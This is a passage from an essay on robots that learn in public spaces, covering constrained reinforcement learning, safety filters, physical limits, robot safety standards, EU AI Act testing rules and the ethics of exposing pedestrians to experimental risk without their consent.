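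If the first policy is safe, any later violation of the limit should stay below a bound that depends on errors in the estimates. Under the team's formula, the software needs at least 212,000 runs per update to estimate a violation rate to within one percentage point, with a 1 in 10,000 allowed chance of error. At ten seconds per run, that is 25 days of continuous operation, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a pavement. The allowed chances of error also add up, so confidence falls to 90% after 1,000 updates.

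The experiments depart from the theory in several ways, which the team discusses openly. They used the average-cost version because the probability version tended to stall learning. They used fewer runs than the proofs require and larger steps than the proofs allow, and they have no precise figure for the bias in their estimates.

The team did all the training in simulation, then ran the policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which crawled and squatted, and on a small Crazyflie drone, which avoided approaching obstacles. For the humanoid, safety meant keeping its body within set heights and, in a simulated walking task, staying upright and balanced. Neither robot's task included bystanders. The tests are good evidence that constraints can still hold when a policy moves from simulation to hardware, but they did not involve exploration in the real world.

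### Safety filters

The methods above shape what a policy learns. A safety filter instead checks each finished decision before it reaches the motors.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

so h can fall only slowly as it nears zero. Let h be the gap to a pedestrian minus half a metre, and let α be 1 per second. At a gap of 2.5 metres, the two may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second, and at 0.7 metres only at 0.2. If she is 1.5 metres away and walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the robot must back away at 0.4. If there is a wall behind it, no action passes the filter.

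*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The filter identifies the object to pick up and the place to put it, and treats nearly everything else in view as an obstacle. It predicts where the gripper and its load will go over the next five actions, which take a quarter of a second. It allows only the actions before the first one predicted to bring the gripper or its load within 6.67 centimetres of an obstacle. If even the first action is too close, the arm retreats a little and the system checks the scene again.

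In 900 simulated runs, the filter cut the share with at least one violation from 71.1% to 22.7%, or 204 runs. The share that finished the task without a violation rose from 6.7% to only 14.6%. In about 63% of the filtered runs, the arm broke no limit but failed at its task. With a policy already trained on safe demonstrations, the filter reduced violations from 52.6% to 6.1%, but safe successes barely rose, from 25.3% to 25.6%.

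The paper does not break down the remaining violations by cause, but its description of the filter suggests some. The filter may miss an obstacle, misidentify it as the object the arm is supposed to touch, or mispredict the arm's motion. Speed is also a problem near people, because the perception step took 171 milliseconds on average. A hand moving at one metre per second covers 17 centimetres in that time, more than twice the filter's threshold.

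With the filter, a real robot arm got past an added obstacle without contact in all 20 runs, compared with none of 20 without the filter. Those 20 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

A filter can also learn what to block. In *SafeMimic* (2025), Bahety, Balaji and colleagues had a wheeled robot with arms watch a person do a household task once, then try variations until it could do the task itself. Networks trained in simulation predicted whether each action would lead to a failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a dropped object. If they predicted failure for every candidate action, the robot reversed its last move. These checks reduced unsafe actions from 14.2% of the total to 0.6%. At that rate, if errors were independent, 100 actions would still have a 45% chance of including at least one that was unsafe. A person watched the trials and flagged unsafe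 actions. The networks covered only failures the team had listed in advance.

### Limits on speed, mass and force

Some limits don't depend on prediction. A speed cap that the learning software can't change still holds when the robot fails to see someone. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a 35 kg delivery robot carries about 39 joules at 1.5 metres per second and about 10 at half that speed. Padding lowers the force of an impact by making the robot stop over a longer distance. If the robot pins someone's leg against a wall at 1.5 metres per second, the average force is nearly 2,000 newtons if it stops within 2 centimetres and about 400 if it stops within 10.

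Humanoids complicate this, because a robot that balances on two legs may fall if an emergency stop cuts its power. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres releases about 410 joules, roughly ten times the energy of the delivery robot at walking pace. In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). It drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*, 2026). Kneeling reduces the distance it can fall, but the robot must detect the person in time.

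### Robot safety standards

Standards turn physical limits into requirements, but the newest ones mainly protect workers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. OEM Magazine reports that the revision incorporates an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. That specification limits contact force and pressure for different parts of the body. ISO 10218 applies to industrial environments, where an employer can train everyone who comes near the robot.

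ISO 13482, which covers service robots in personal and commercial use, is the standard that most closely fits a delivery or household robot. It dates from 2014, and by June 2026 the final draft of its second edition was in ISO's approval phase. The new edition bases its safety requirements on the conditions under which people and robots touch.

Humanoids fit badly into this system because most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing, according to IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association. ISO is writing a standard for robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, which was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, written by a supplier involved in the work, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline, which would put completion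 in mid-2028. But the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A humanoid in a shop would fall outside its scope and would have to be covered by other standards, such as ISO 13482.

China is considering binding rules. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026). On 2 December it announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The ethics standard would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. Zhou and Zhang mention no similar rule for bystanders. The standards have no technical limits yet, because the consultation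 is about whether to write them.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with less attention to standards and social effects. It also found that standards lag behind the technology.

### What the guarantees leave out

A cost limit covers only what the robot's software records as a cost. If the robot fails to detect a person, or its bumper does not register a wheel going over someone's foot, the recorded cost is zero. In practice SOOPER learns its cost function from data, so it could learn from unrecorded contacts that a dangerous move is harmless. The robot would then appear to be within its limit while hurting people.

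Nearly every assumption holds less well for children, who are harder to predict than adults. They are also shorter, so a knee-high robot that would hit an adult's shin could hit a toddler in the stomach. Because they are lighter, the same collision moves them faster. If a 35 kg robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second strikes someone and the two move off together, a 70 kg adult reaches 0.5 metres per second and a 15 kg child reaches about 1. Limits written for workplaces do not have to account for these differences, and a cost function that assigns 1 to every contact does not reflect them.

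A robot can also injure someone without touching them. An elderly man may step back from a robot that appears suddenly at a corner and fall off the kerb. The software records no contact, and if the robot has already moved on, its cameras may not show the fall. A penalty for coming too close would cover some of these cases, but how much a robot startles someone also depends on its noise, its speed and whether they saw it approaching.

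A cost function can also omit the same harms as a reward, such as blocking a wheelchair user. Safety measures can add to these harms, because cautious robots usually slow down, back off or stop. In the CarryOn simulations, most filtered runs ended without a violation but also without finishing the task. A robot in that position on a narrow pavement is an obstacle, even though it is perfectly safe by its own cost function.

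## Whether passers-by can give or refuse consent

Speed caps and safety filters reduce the risk to pedestrians, but pedestrians have not agreed to the risk that remains. Every condition of informed consent, from being told about the risk to being able to withdraw, is hard to meet on a pavement.

### Asking for consent in the street

Suppose the woman on the narrow pavement notices the robot when it is ten metres away. If both move at walking pace, they meet about three and a half seconds later, enough time for her to read about 14 words. That is too few to explain why the robot is learning, what the risks are and what will happen to the recordings.

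A passer-by may not notice the robot at all. In the Sydney campus study *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, people went past a stuck robot roughly 13,200 times in 15.5 hours at three sites. For much of that time most of them did not notice it, even though no other mobile robots were operating on the campus. Talking to everyone would also have been impractical, because a one-minute conversation with each passer-by on the busiest path would have kept 28 staff busy at once.

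People who do stop can still misunderstand whether the robot is learning from them. Four of those who helped the Sydney robot did so partly because they thought they were helping to train its software, but a hidden researcher was driving it with a gamepad. With a real learning robot, people would probably fail to realize they were helping to train it, because a delivery robot at work looks like a finished product.

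In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) studied two robotic rubbish bins that approached people in Astor Place, a plaza in Manhattan. They analysed 274 interactions and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. People wanted to know who had deployed the bins and why, and the answer affected whether they wanted to engage. They had few technical questions but many about the camera, such as whether it was recording and who could see the video. People who don't ask how a robot works are unlikely to ask whether it is learning from them, so the operator would have to tell them without being asked.

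Refusing can also be inconvenient or impossible. If avoiding the robot takes a 100-metre detour, or about 70 seconds, someone who makes it 500 times a year loses about ten hours. A wheelchair user may have no other route. Stepping aside doesn't show agreement either, since the person may only be avoiding a collision.

Some people can't leave the space where a robot is working. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport. One robot drove up to a gate just as passengers were coming off a plane, and they had to walk around it until a supervisor drove it away. Another stopped in front of a mother and child, then set off again into their new path, and the mother had to pull the child along to get past. Even when people can leave, doing so doesn't erase what the robot has already recorded or learned.

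Consent is more realistic where there are fewer people and the operator knows who they are. The owner of a home robot can tell a dinner guest about it at the door and switch it off if the guest objects. A hospital could ask patients on admission and keep the robot away from those who refuse, as long as refusing doesn't affect their care. This would work less well for visitors and emergency patients.

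### Who counts as a human subject

Research rules don't require consent from everyone a study affects. They protect *human subjects*. Under the Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on research with people, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does at least one of the following:

- obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses them;
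- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information or identifiable biological samples.

Changing a person's surroundings for research can count as an intervention. Information about behaviour counts as private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording it, which is rarely true in a street. A study in which a robot only records pedestrians may therefore have no human subjects, even if the recordings show recognisable faces.

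An exploring robot is different, because researchers have put it in a pedestrian's path and are using her reaction to change its policy. That looks like obtaining information through an intervention. The researchers could reply that the information is about the robot, not the pedestrian. This is plausible if they are measuring wheel slip, but much less so if the robot is learning how people respond when it cuts in front of them. In practice, the narrower view of what counts as information about a person can prevail, as it did for the café experiment by Hirose and colleagues.

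Even when someone is a human subject, an ethics committee can waive consent, or parts of it, under these conditions:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
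- where appropriate, the researchers will give subjects more information afterwards.

*Minimal risk* means that the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

The practicability condition becomes easier to meet as the crowd grows, because asking everyone becomes harder. It therefore gives the least protection when a robot affects the most people, so much depends on the judgement about risk. The standard for that judgement could also shift as delivery robots become common, because committees may come to treat the danger of being hit by one as part of daily life, even though the people exposed to it never accepted it.

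The Common Rule applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply it to all their research, but a company that tests robots with its own money generally doesn't have to follow it. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a company can argue that it is only improving its own product. A university researcher may therefore need an ethics review for a small robot study even when a company running a much larger test does not.

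### What robot researchers do

Cornell University's ethics committee gave the New York team a partial waiver of consent. It found that the study posed no more than minimal risk, that it could not practicably be done without changing the consent process, and that the change would not harm participants' rights or welfare. The team put up no flyers because they wanted people to behave naturally. After someone had interacted with a bin, a researcher asked for verbal consent to an interview and to the use of the video. The team did not collect signatures, since a signed form would have been the only record linking a person to the study. They did not ask for consent from people who only passed by, because they considered those encounters trivial.

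In *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) describe how two researchers sat at the edge of the plaza and secretly drove the robotic bins. The team acknowledges that this could count as deception. Bystanders sometimes talked about the robots with one of the drivers without realizing who they were talking to. Pretending to know nothing would have turned the project into a deception study. After consulting the university's ethics office, the team decided that drivers would say the robots were part of a university study and offer to answer further questions later.

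Asking for consent afterwards works better for recordings than for physical risk, because someone who refuses can keep her video out of a study but can't undo a collision. Asking afterwards also produces a biased sample. People who disliked the bins usually left or refused to be interviewed, so the researchers mostly heard from those who liked them.

Brown and colleagues recorded many hundreds of people at the airport and considered it impractical to ask everyone for consent. They had written permission from the airport authority and consent from the cleaning staff who guided them. They wore signs with a camera symbol and the words "recording for research", turned their cameras away from people who seemed uncomfortable, and blurred faces in the published extracts. Their university and the country where they filmed did not require ethics-board approval for non-biomedical research.

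The airport's robots would have been cleaning the floors anyway, so the study added cameras but little physical risk. A team that brings an exploring robot into a public place adds more physical risk, because the robot wouldn't otherwise be there.

For *A Service Robot in the Wild* (2024), Arreghini, Abbate and colleagues tracked 1,777 people in Switzerland over about five hours while a small robot on a table offered them chocolate. A one-minute conversation with each person would have taken almost 30 hours, and the team judged it unfeasible to stop everyone to ask for consent. A local ethics committee approved the study. The software analysed faces and gaze to predict who would interact with the robot, but the team recorded only non-identifying data, such as the paths of people's torsos. They placed the table where people could pass without changing course. Two signs invited people to help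 themselves to chocolate, but this wording did not tell them that the system was tracking them.

Keeping only anonymous data protects privacy but makes withdrawal nearly impossible. If a passer-by asked Arreghini and colleagues to delete her data, they would have no obvious way to tell which of the 1,777 paths was hers.

People secretly teleoperated the robots in New York and Sydney, choosing every movement. The New York drivers had instructions not to run into anyone or accelerate towards people at close range. Each bin moved only while its driver held down a button, and its motors shut off if it received no signal for a second. The team first proposed robotic chairs but dropped the idea because moving chairs might be a hazard.

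These precautions support a finding of minimal risk, but that finding doesn't apply to a robot that explores. In the April 2026 experiment by Nagahisa and colleagues, the robot still often hit real pedestrians after extra training, although the test was deliberately hard. A slow, light, padded robot might pose only minimal risk while exploring, but its developers would need evidence from that robot to show this.

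Approval would also have to cover policies that don't exist yet. When one of the New York bins got stuck, the drivers began pushing it free with the other, and the team added this to its protocol for later sessions. If a robot updates its policy every minute, its team can't go back to a committee each time. The committee would have to approve limits on how the robot may change, such as a fixed top speed, and require the team to stop if collisions exceeded an agreed rate.

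### Testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has consent rules for some tests outside the laboratory, and they apply to companies as well as universities. Under Article 60, a developer must write a testing plan covering the aims, methods, place, duration, population and monitoring. The national market surveillance authority must approve the plan, although silence for 30 days counts as approval where national law allows. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for six more. The developer must provide qualified supervision, report serious incidents and accept liability under existing law for any damage.

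Subjects of the test must give informed consent before they take part. The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires the developer to tell them:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause;
- the conditions of the test and how long they will take part;
- their right to refuse or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason and without any penalty;
- how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded;
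- the test's identification number and whom to contact.

The developer must date and document the consent and give the subject a copy. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* treats consent to the test as separate from consent to the use of personal data under data protection law.

Under Article 60, a subject who withdraws can demand immediate and permanent deletion of her personal data, but her withdrawal does not affect "activities already carried out". A developer would probably argue that this lets it keep a policy it has already trained. The article does not mention trained models, so whether the developer can do this is unsettled.

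The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in real-world testing, but it is unclear whether this includes someone who walks past the robot. On a broad reading it does, because testing a pavement robot partly means testing how it and pedestrians respond to each other. Recital 141 justifies the safeguards by the possible consequences of testing for individuals, and a bystander can suffer those consequences without having volunteered. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, where asking would prevent the test, which suggests that other developers can't skip consent just because it is impractical. If this reading is right, a developer testing a robot on an open pavement under these rules would need the consent of everyone who came near it.

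On a narrow reading, only people the developer has recruited or knowingly included are subjects. "Participates" usually means taking part, and a dated consent form that states the expected length of participation makes sense for a volunteer but not for a passer-by. The Act also defines its scope using a wider term, "affected persons", which the legislators could have used here. A bystander would still benefit from the approved plan, the supervision and the rules on liability, but she would have no right to refuse. The requirement to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability also applies only to subjects, so it would not cover a toddler on the pavement.

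The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, and developers have an obvious reason to prefer it. But it oddly gives a volunteer more protection than a stranger who faces the same robot without having agreed to anything. Drone law avoids some of this uncertainty by defining "uninvolved person" separately.

In July 2026, the EU changed which systems these rules cover. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 60 had covered only high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Machinery now comes under a new Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow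 real-world testing.

| System | Rule on real-world testing |
|---|---|
| High-risk use listed in Annex III | Article 60 |
| High-risk AI in a medical device or another Section A product | Article 60 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Article 60a, if the member state has adopted a testing framework |
| AI that is not high-risk | Neither article |
| System already on the market or in service | Neither article |

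A member state that allows tests under Article 60a must require a plan agreed with the authorities and keep the duties on consent, withdrawal and deletion. Article 60 also requires that the system's decisions can be reversed, but a member state need not require this under Article 60a. This may be realistic for robots, since nobody can reverse a collision.

The wider testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Equivalent requirements for machinery should apply by August 2028.

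A delivery robot will usually count as machinery, but its AI is not automatically high-risk. To be high-risk, the AI must be a safety component or itself a product covered by the relevant law, and the product must need an outside conformity assessment. Navigation software whose failure could send the robot into someone probably meets the first condition, but the robot may not meet the second. University robots may fall outside the AI Act, which exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

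The biggest gap probably concerns robots already in service. Articles 60 and 60a cover testing before a system goes on the market or into service. If a company retrains its working delivery robots on their logs, these articles give pedestrians no right to refuse, even on the broad reading.

### Signs, sounds and stop requests

When an operator can't get consent, it can still inform people and make the robot easier to avoid. In *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) list 48 topics for researchers to consider, drawing on their own deployments and interviews with six experts. They recommend telling the public about a robot before and during its deployment, checking that signs are visible and moving them if they aren't. They also recommend giving people a way to contact the researchers, for example to have their data removed. The advice is sensible, but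 it comes from experience, not from tests of how well people understood the signs.

A sign on the robot itself usually comes too late, because anyone close enough to read it is already in view of the cameras. A sign at the entrance to the street gives people time to choose another route. Even then, a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that people consented. Nobody at the airport approached Brown and colleagues about the filming or asked to withdraw, but passers-by may have been in a hurry or missed the signs.

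Lights, flags and sounds can attract attention without conveying a message. The Sydney team added a waving flag to their robot, which made little difference. They then added a two-note beep, which made more people look, including some who were absorbed in their phones. But of the 21 people interviewed who had noticed the robot and walked on, nine hadn't realised it needed help. Two of them took the flag for a greeting, and three people thought the beep was a warning not to bump into the robot. These signals were requests for help, so this is only indirect evidence about notices, but a light that means "this robot is learning" would probably be just as hard to interpret. Bu and colleagues suggest showing what happens to video with standard icons, which people could learn to recognise as they do the recycling symbol.

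A spoken notice can be more specific than a sign and can reach people who can't see or read one. For a blind pedestrian it may be the only notice that works, and it should say both that the robot is recording and which side it will pass on. Constant announcements on a busy street could drown out the traffic sounds she uses to find her way. Deaf people need a visual notice, so no single signal is enough. The checklist recommends adjustable volume and displays that people can read in bright light.

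Keeping the robot out of people's way is more reliable than posting a sign, because it also protects people who never notice the sign. The table in Switzerland stood where people could walk past freely. At the airport, staff preferred to run the cleaning robots at night, when the gates were less busy. A developer could limit exploration to quiet hours and wide pavements, and use a fixed policy at other times and places. In New York, the team temporarily moved the bins to a traffic island with a subway entrance, and people complained that they were dangerous. Those complaints were a form of refusal, and the simplest way to respect it would have been to choose a different site.

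A stop request comes closest to individual refusal. A pedestrian could raise a hand or say "stop", and the robot would end any exploration near her and mark the recording for deletion. The robot would have to recognise the request, and even a human driver may fail to do so. The drivers of the New York robot bins had instructions to respond to people's requests, but they had no live access to the bins' cameras or microphones, so they could miss what people said to the bins.

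Stopping can also be the wrong response. When the airport robots halted in front of people, it was unclear whether they were giving way or were stuck. It would be better for the robot to switch to a cautious fixed policy, move aside and keep its distance. It should still detect the person who refused so that it can avoid her, since she has opted out only of the training. If many people refused, the training data would contain fewer encounters with people who dislike robots, and the policy might handle such encounters worse. The developer could reduce this problem by recruiting volunteers to react to the robot in similar ways.

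A bystander who later wants her data deleted needs to identify the recording. A large identification number on the robot would help, since she could report it with the time and place. Without one, she might have to send the company a photograph of herself so it could find her in the video.

None of these measures works well for young children. A small child can't read a sign or understand what it means for a robot to learn, and may run up to the robot because it looks like a toy. A parent can refuse on the child's behalf, but may be several metres away when the robot appears. Near a school or playground, ruling out exploration is safer than relying on a notice.

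A person with dementia may understand a notice and forget it before the robot arrives, or may be frightened by a machine that talks. If she stands still, that doesn't show whether she has agreed, is confused or is waiting for the robot to go. An operator can't know which passers-by on a street have dementia, but in a care home it can find out in advance which residents do. It can then ask each resident for consent, as far as she is able to decide, and consult whoever is legally entitled to decide for her if she can't. It can also keep the robot away from anyone who is distressed by it.

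## Arguments about imposing experimental risk without consent

Developers can't get informed consent from everyone who walks past a learning robot, and the law rarely requires them to try. Whether they should therefore keep their robots off the streets depends on when it is permissible to expose people to experimental risk without their consent.

### Public testing as human experimentation

Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, argue that some developers are already experimenting on the public by releasing robots and AI systems widely while still testing their safety. They say that doing this with COVID-19 vaccines would have been grossly irresponsible, even in the worst of the pandemic. They call a technology *safety-critical* if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, whatever its makers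 designed it for. This definition covers harm from a machine that works as intended, so it could include a robot that routinely sends pedestrians into the road.

Millar and Heppner borrow three principles from medical ethics. The first is informed consent, which would require a developer to tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. Their example is a Facebook experiment that altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether it affected their emotions. Facebook could have asked those users through their accounts, but a robot's operator has no list of the pedestrians the robot will encounter, and Millar and Heppner don't explain how consent would work for them.

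The second principle is to keep the existing standard of care. A medical trial normally can't deny patients the best proven treatment in order to test a new one. Uber broke the equivalent rule, they argue, when it switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking on its test cars, one of which killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. For a pavement robot, the principle would stop a developer from disabling the speed cap or bumper switch because it interferes with a test. The principle is harder to apply to a street that has never had robots, because the existing standard there is arguably a pavement without them, which would rule out any test.

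The third principle is adverse event reporting. Canadian drug rules require companies to report serious reactions, such as those that hospitalize or disable someone or threaten their life. Millar and Heppner suggest using similar reports to halt a robot test when harm exceeds an agreed threshold, and to inform the public about the risks. For pavement robots, the reports should probably include minor injuries and near misses, and pedestrians should be able to file them, since a robot's logs can miss a fall that the robot caused.

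Millar and Heppner argue mainly from consistency. If people deserve these protections from a drug company, someone needs to explain why they don't deserve them from a robot company. Millar and Heppner are not asking for randomised trials of robots or onerous testing before release, and they leave open whether the principles should be law, industry standards or good practice.

*Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) finds no convincing reason to hold university research to stricter ethics rules than company tests. Both include risky and harmless projects, take place in the same streets, and can serve profit or the public. Mollen admits that the argument is less conclusive about whether university researchers have special professional duties. He also notes that there is little evidence that ethics rules prevent abuse, and that the rules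 could equally be made consistent by relaxing them for universities.

Unequal rules for universities and companies make evasion easy. Cornell University's ethics board decided it didn't need to review the Facebook experiment, because Facebook had collected the data and Cornell's researchers were only analysing them. A university could use the same reasoning to study a delivery company's logs of startled pedestrians without ethics review.

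### Patients, learner drivers and vetoes

One objection to the drug-trial comparison is that researchers need their subjects, whereas bystanders only happen to be nearby. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, treats this as a moral difference. Researchers use subjects as a means to their results, so they normally need consent before exposing them to substantial risks. Researchers may also put bystanders at risk, but without using them as a means.

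Walen's reasoning helps a developer whose robot is learning to climb kerbs, because the robot could learn the same thing on an empty street. It doesn't help much if the robot is learning how pedestrians react when it cuts in front of them. The robot can't learn this without pedestrians, so by the same reasoning they look more like subjects than bystanders. They are also worse off in one respect than many patients in drug trials, who may hope that the experimental drug will help them.

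Another objection is that society already allows learner drivers on the road without anyone's consent, although they are dangerous while they gain experience. But it does so under conditions such as supervision and insurance. The arrangement is also roughly reciprocal, because most adults have been learners or depend on people who were. And a fleet of robots that shares a policy can spread a mistake to every robot in a single update, whereas a learner driver's bad habits affect only that driver's own driving. The comparison therefore supports allowing robots to learn in public under strict conditions.

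The strongest objection to a right to refuse every risk is that it would stop almost everything. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that each resident of a town could then forbid everyone else to drive there or to heat a house with coal. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, shows that such a right can contradict itself. If Steel drives, he slightly raises a pedestrian's risk of death, but if he stays at home, he slightly raises the risk that his floor will collapse on the neighbour below. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour can't both have a veto. Similarly, if a delivery robot stays in the laboratory, a moped may deliver the dinner instead, and that endangers people too.

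This defeats the idea that each passer-by can veto any test. But it doesn't follow that a developer may impose whatever risk it likes.

### Rights, totals and fair exchange

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights has to be before imposing it stops being a violation. He found a probability limit hard to defend. The tradition of rights he was discussing sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A minimum probability for uncertain harms would therefore need a justification from outside the theory.

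The main alternative is to weight benefits and harms by their probability and choose the option with the best total. Hansson tests this with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 with the repair and 10 with the release, so this method requires sending the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him.

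Suppose a company trains its delivery robots for a year in a poor district and then sells the service in a rich one. The figures are invented:

- The poor district has 20,000 residents. Training gives each of them an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury, so the expected number of injuries is two.
- The rich district has 200,000 residents. The trained robots replace delivery mopeds there and cut each resident's risk by 1 in 20,000 a year, which prevents ten injuries in the first year.
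- The company doesn't offer the service in the poor district, because too few people there could pay for it.

If we consider only the total number of injuries, the training is acceptable because it prevents eight more than it causes. By that standard, it would be just as acceptable even if the company had picked the poor district because people there rarely sue. An absolute right not to face any risk would forbid not only the training but also the mopeds.

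Hansson looks for a rule between these extremes. He starts from a right not to face risks that other people create, and asks when something can override it. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would protect the poor district from the training, but it would also rule out driving, because a stranger's driving doesn't benefit most of the people it endangers. So he considers letting people exchange the same risk, so that you may drive near me if I may drive near you. This fits learner drivers well but not the robots, because residents of the rich district never meet the untrained ones.

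But that rule is too narrow, because people also exchange different kinds of risk. You may live near a factory whose products you don't use, while someone else lives near the factory that makes what you buy. Hansson therefore asks whether a whole system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage. The risk imposed on residents of the poor district might pass this test, since they also use cars and other technologies whose risks fall partly on other people.

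A system can benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society where one class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. His final rule excludes this by requiring an equitable system, in which each person who bears the risks gets a fair share of the advantages.

Whether the robot company breaks this rule depends on what happens elsewhere. The exchange may be fair if the rich district hosts risky tests of its own and the poor one shares in the results, but not if companies regularly train in poor districts and sell in rich ones. The company could spread the training over both districts, which would cut each person's training risk to 1 in 110,000 if the expected number of injuries stayed at two. It could also offer an affordable service in the poor district. If the service reduced injuries there at the same rate as in the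 rich district, two years of it would make up for the year of training.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary. Its weakness is that almost any burden can look fair if the system is large enough, because a company could always claim that residents benefit from some other technology. Someone independent would need to track which districts host tests and which get the products.

### Judging a risk before or after someone is hurt

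Contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judges actions by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on her own behalf, so many small gains can't simply add up to outweigh one person's serious loss. Contractualists disagree about what someone can object to when an action is risky. On the *ex ante* view, she can object to the chance of harm she faces beforehand. On the *ex post* view, whoever gets hurt can object to the injury itself, however unlikely it was.

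On the ex ante view, each resident of the poor district can object to an extra 1 in 10,000 risk from the training, and each resident of the rich district can object that without the training they would miss a 1 in 20,000 reduction in risk. The poor residents have the stronger objection, so the training is wrong. If the company cut the training risk to 1 in 40,000, the rich residents would have the stronger objection and the training would become acceptable, even though the poor residents would still gain nothing from it.

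The original plan has an 86% chance of seriously injuring at least one person in the poor district. Judged ex post, an injured person's objection is based on the injury itself, such as a broken hip, and her good odds beforehand don't weaken it. If the rich district gained only faster dinner deliveries, her objection would clearly win. But without the training, people in the rich district would suffer similar injuries from mopeds. Contractualists also disagree about whether the number of people on each side should then decide.

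The ex post view seems to rule out much ordinary driving, because some trips made for trivial reasons kill people. The ex ante view depends on how much the company knows. A low average risk can hide a much higher risk to the few residents whom the robot's sensors handle badly, and a company that never checked would know only the average. The ex ante view is probably more practical for robots, but only if developers must find out who bears the risk before relying on that view.

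### Third parties in medical research

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study endangers people outside it. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect consenting volunteers, who might then infect people who have not consented. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* gives the example of an experimental change to a home, which can endanger occupants who are not in the study. US federal research rules mention only a duty to minimise risks to subjects, and Steel notes that they set no specific limit on risks to anyone else.

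Some writers question whether ethics boards should consider third parties at all. Others argue that researchers have a general duty to avoid causing harm, so boards should step in when they can identify and prevent a risk to third parties. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues encountered the problem of bystander risk while serving on an expert panel about a challenge trial. They found in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) that much existing regulation handles it poorly. The issue was still unsettled three years later, when the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2021) held a workshop on whether researchers are responsible for protecting third parties. Its opening session included talks on who these third parties are.

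The case for protecting bystanders seems stronger. Steel cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who points out that participants and bystanders are moral equals, so protecting bystanders less is hard to justify. An ethics board that ignored bystanders could approve a robot study that might bruise one of them, even though it could reject a study that posed the same risk to a volunteer.

Researchers can protect third parties by asking for their consent, which gives each of them a veto over the research, or by reducing the risk to them to almost nothing. A report on proposed Zika challenge trials, which Steel quotes, took the second approach because third parties generally can't know about such risks, protect themselves or consent. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that researchers can bring the risk close to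 zero by following strict biosafety measures and isolating volunteers while they are contagious. Isolation is a considerable burden on the volunteers.

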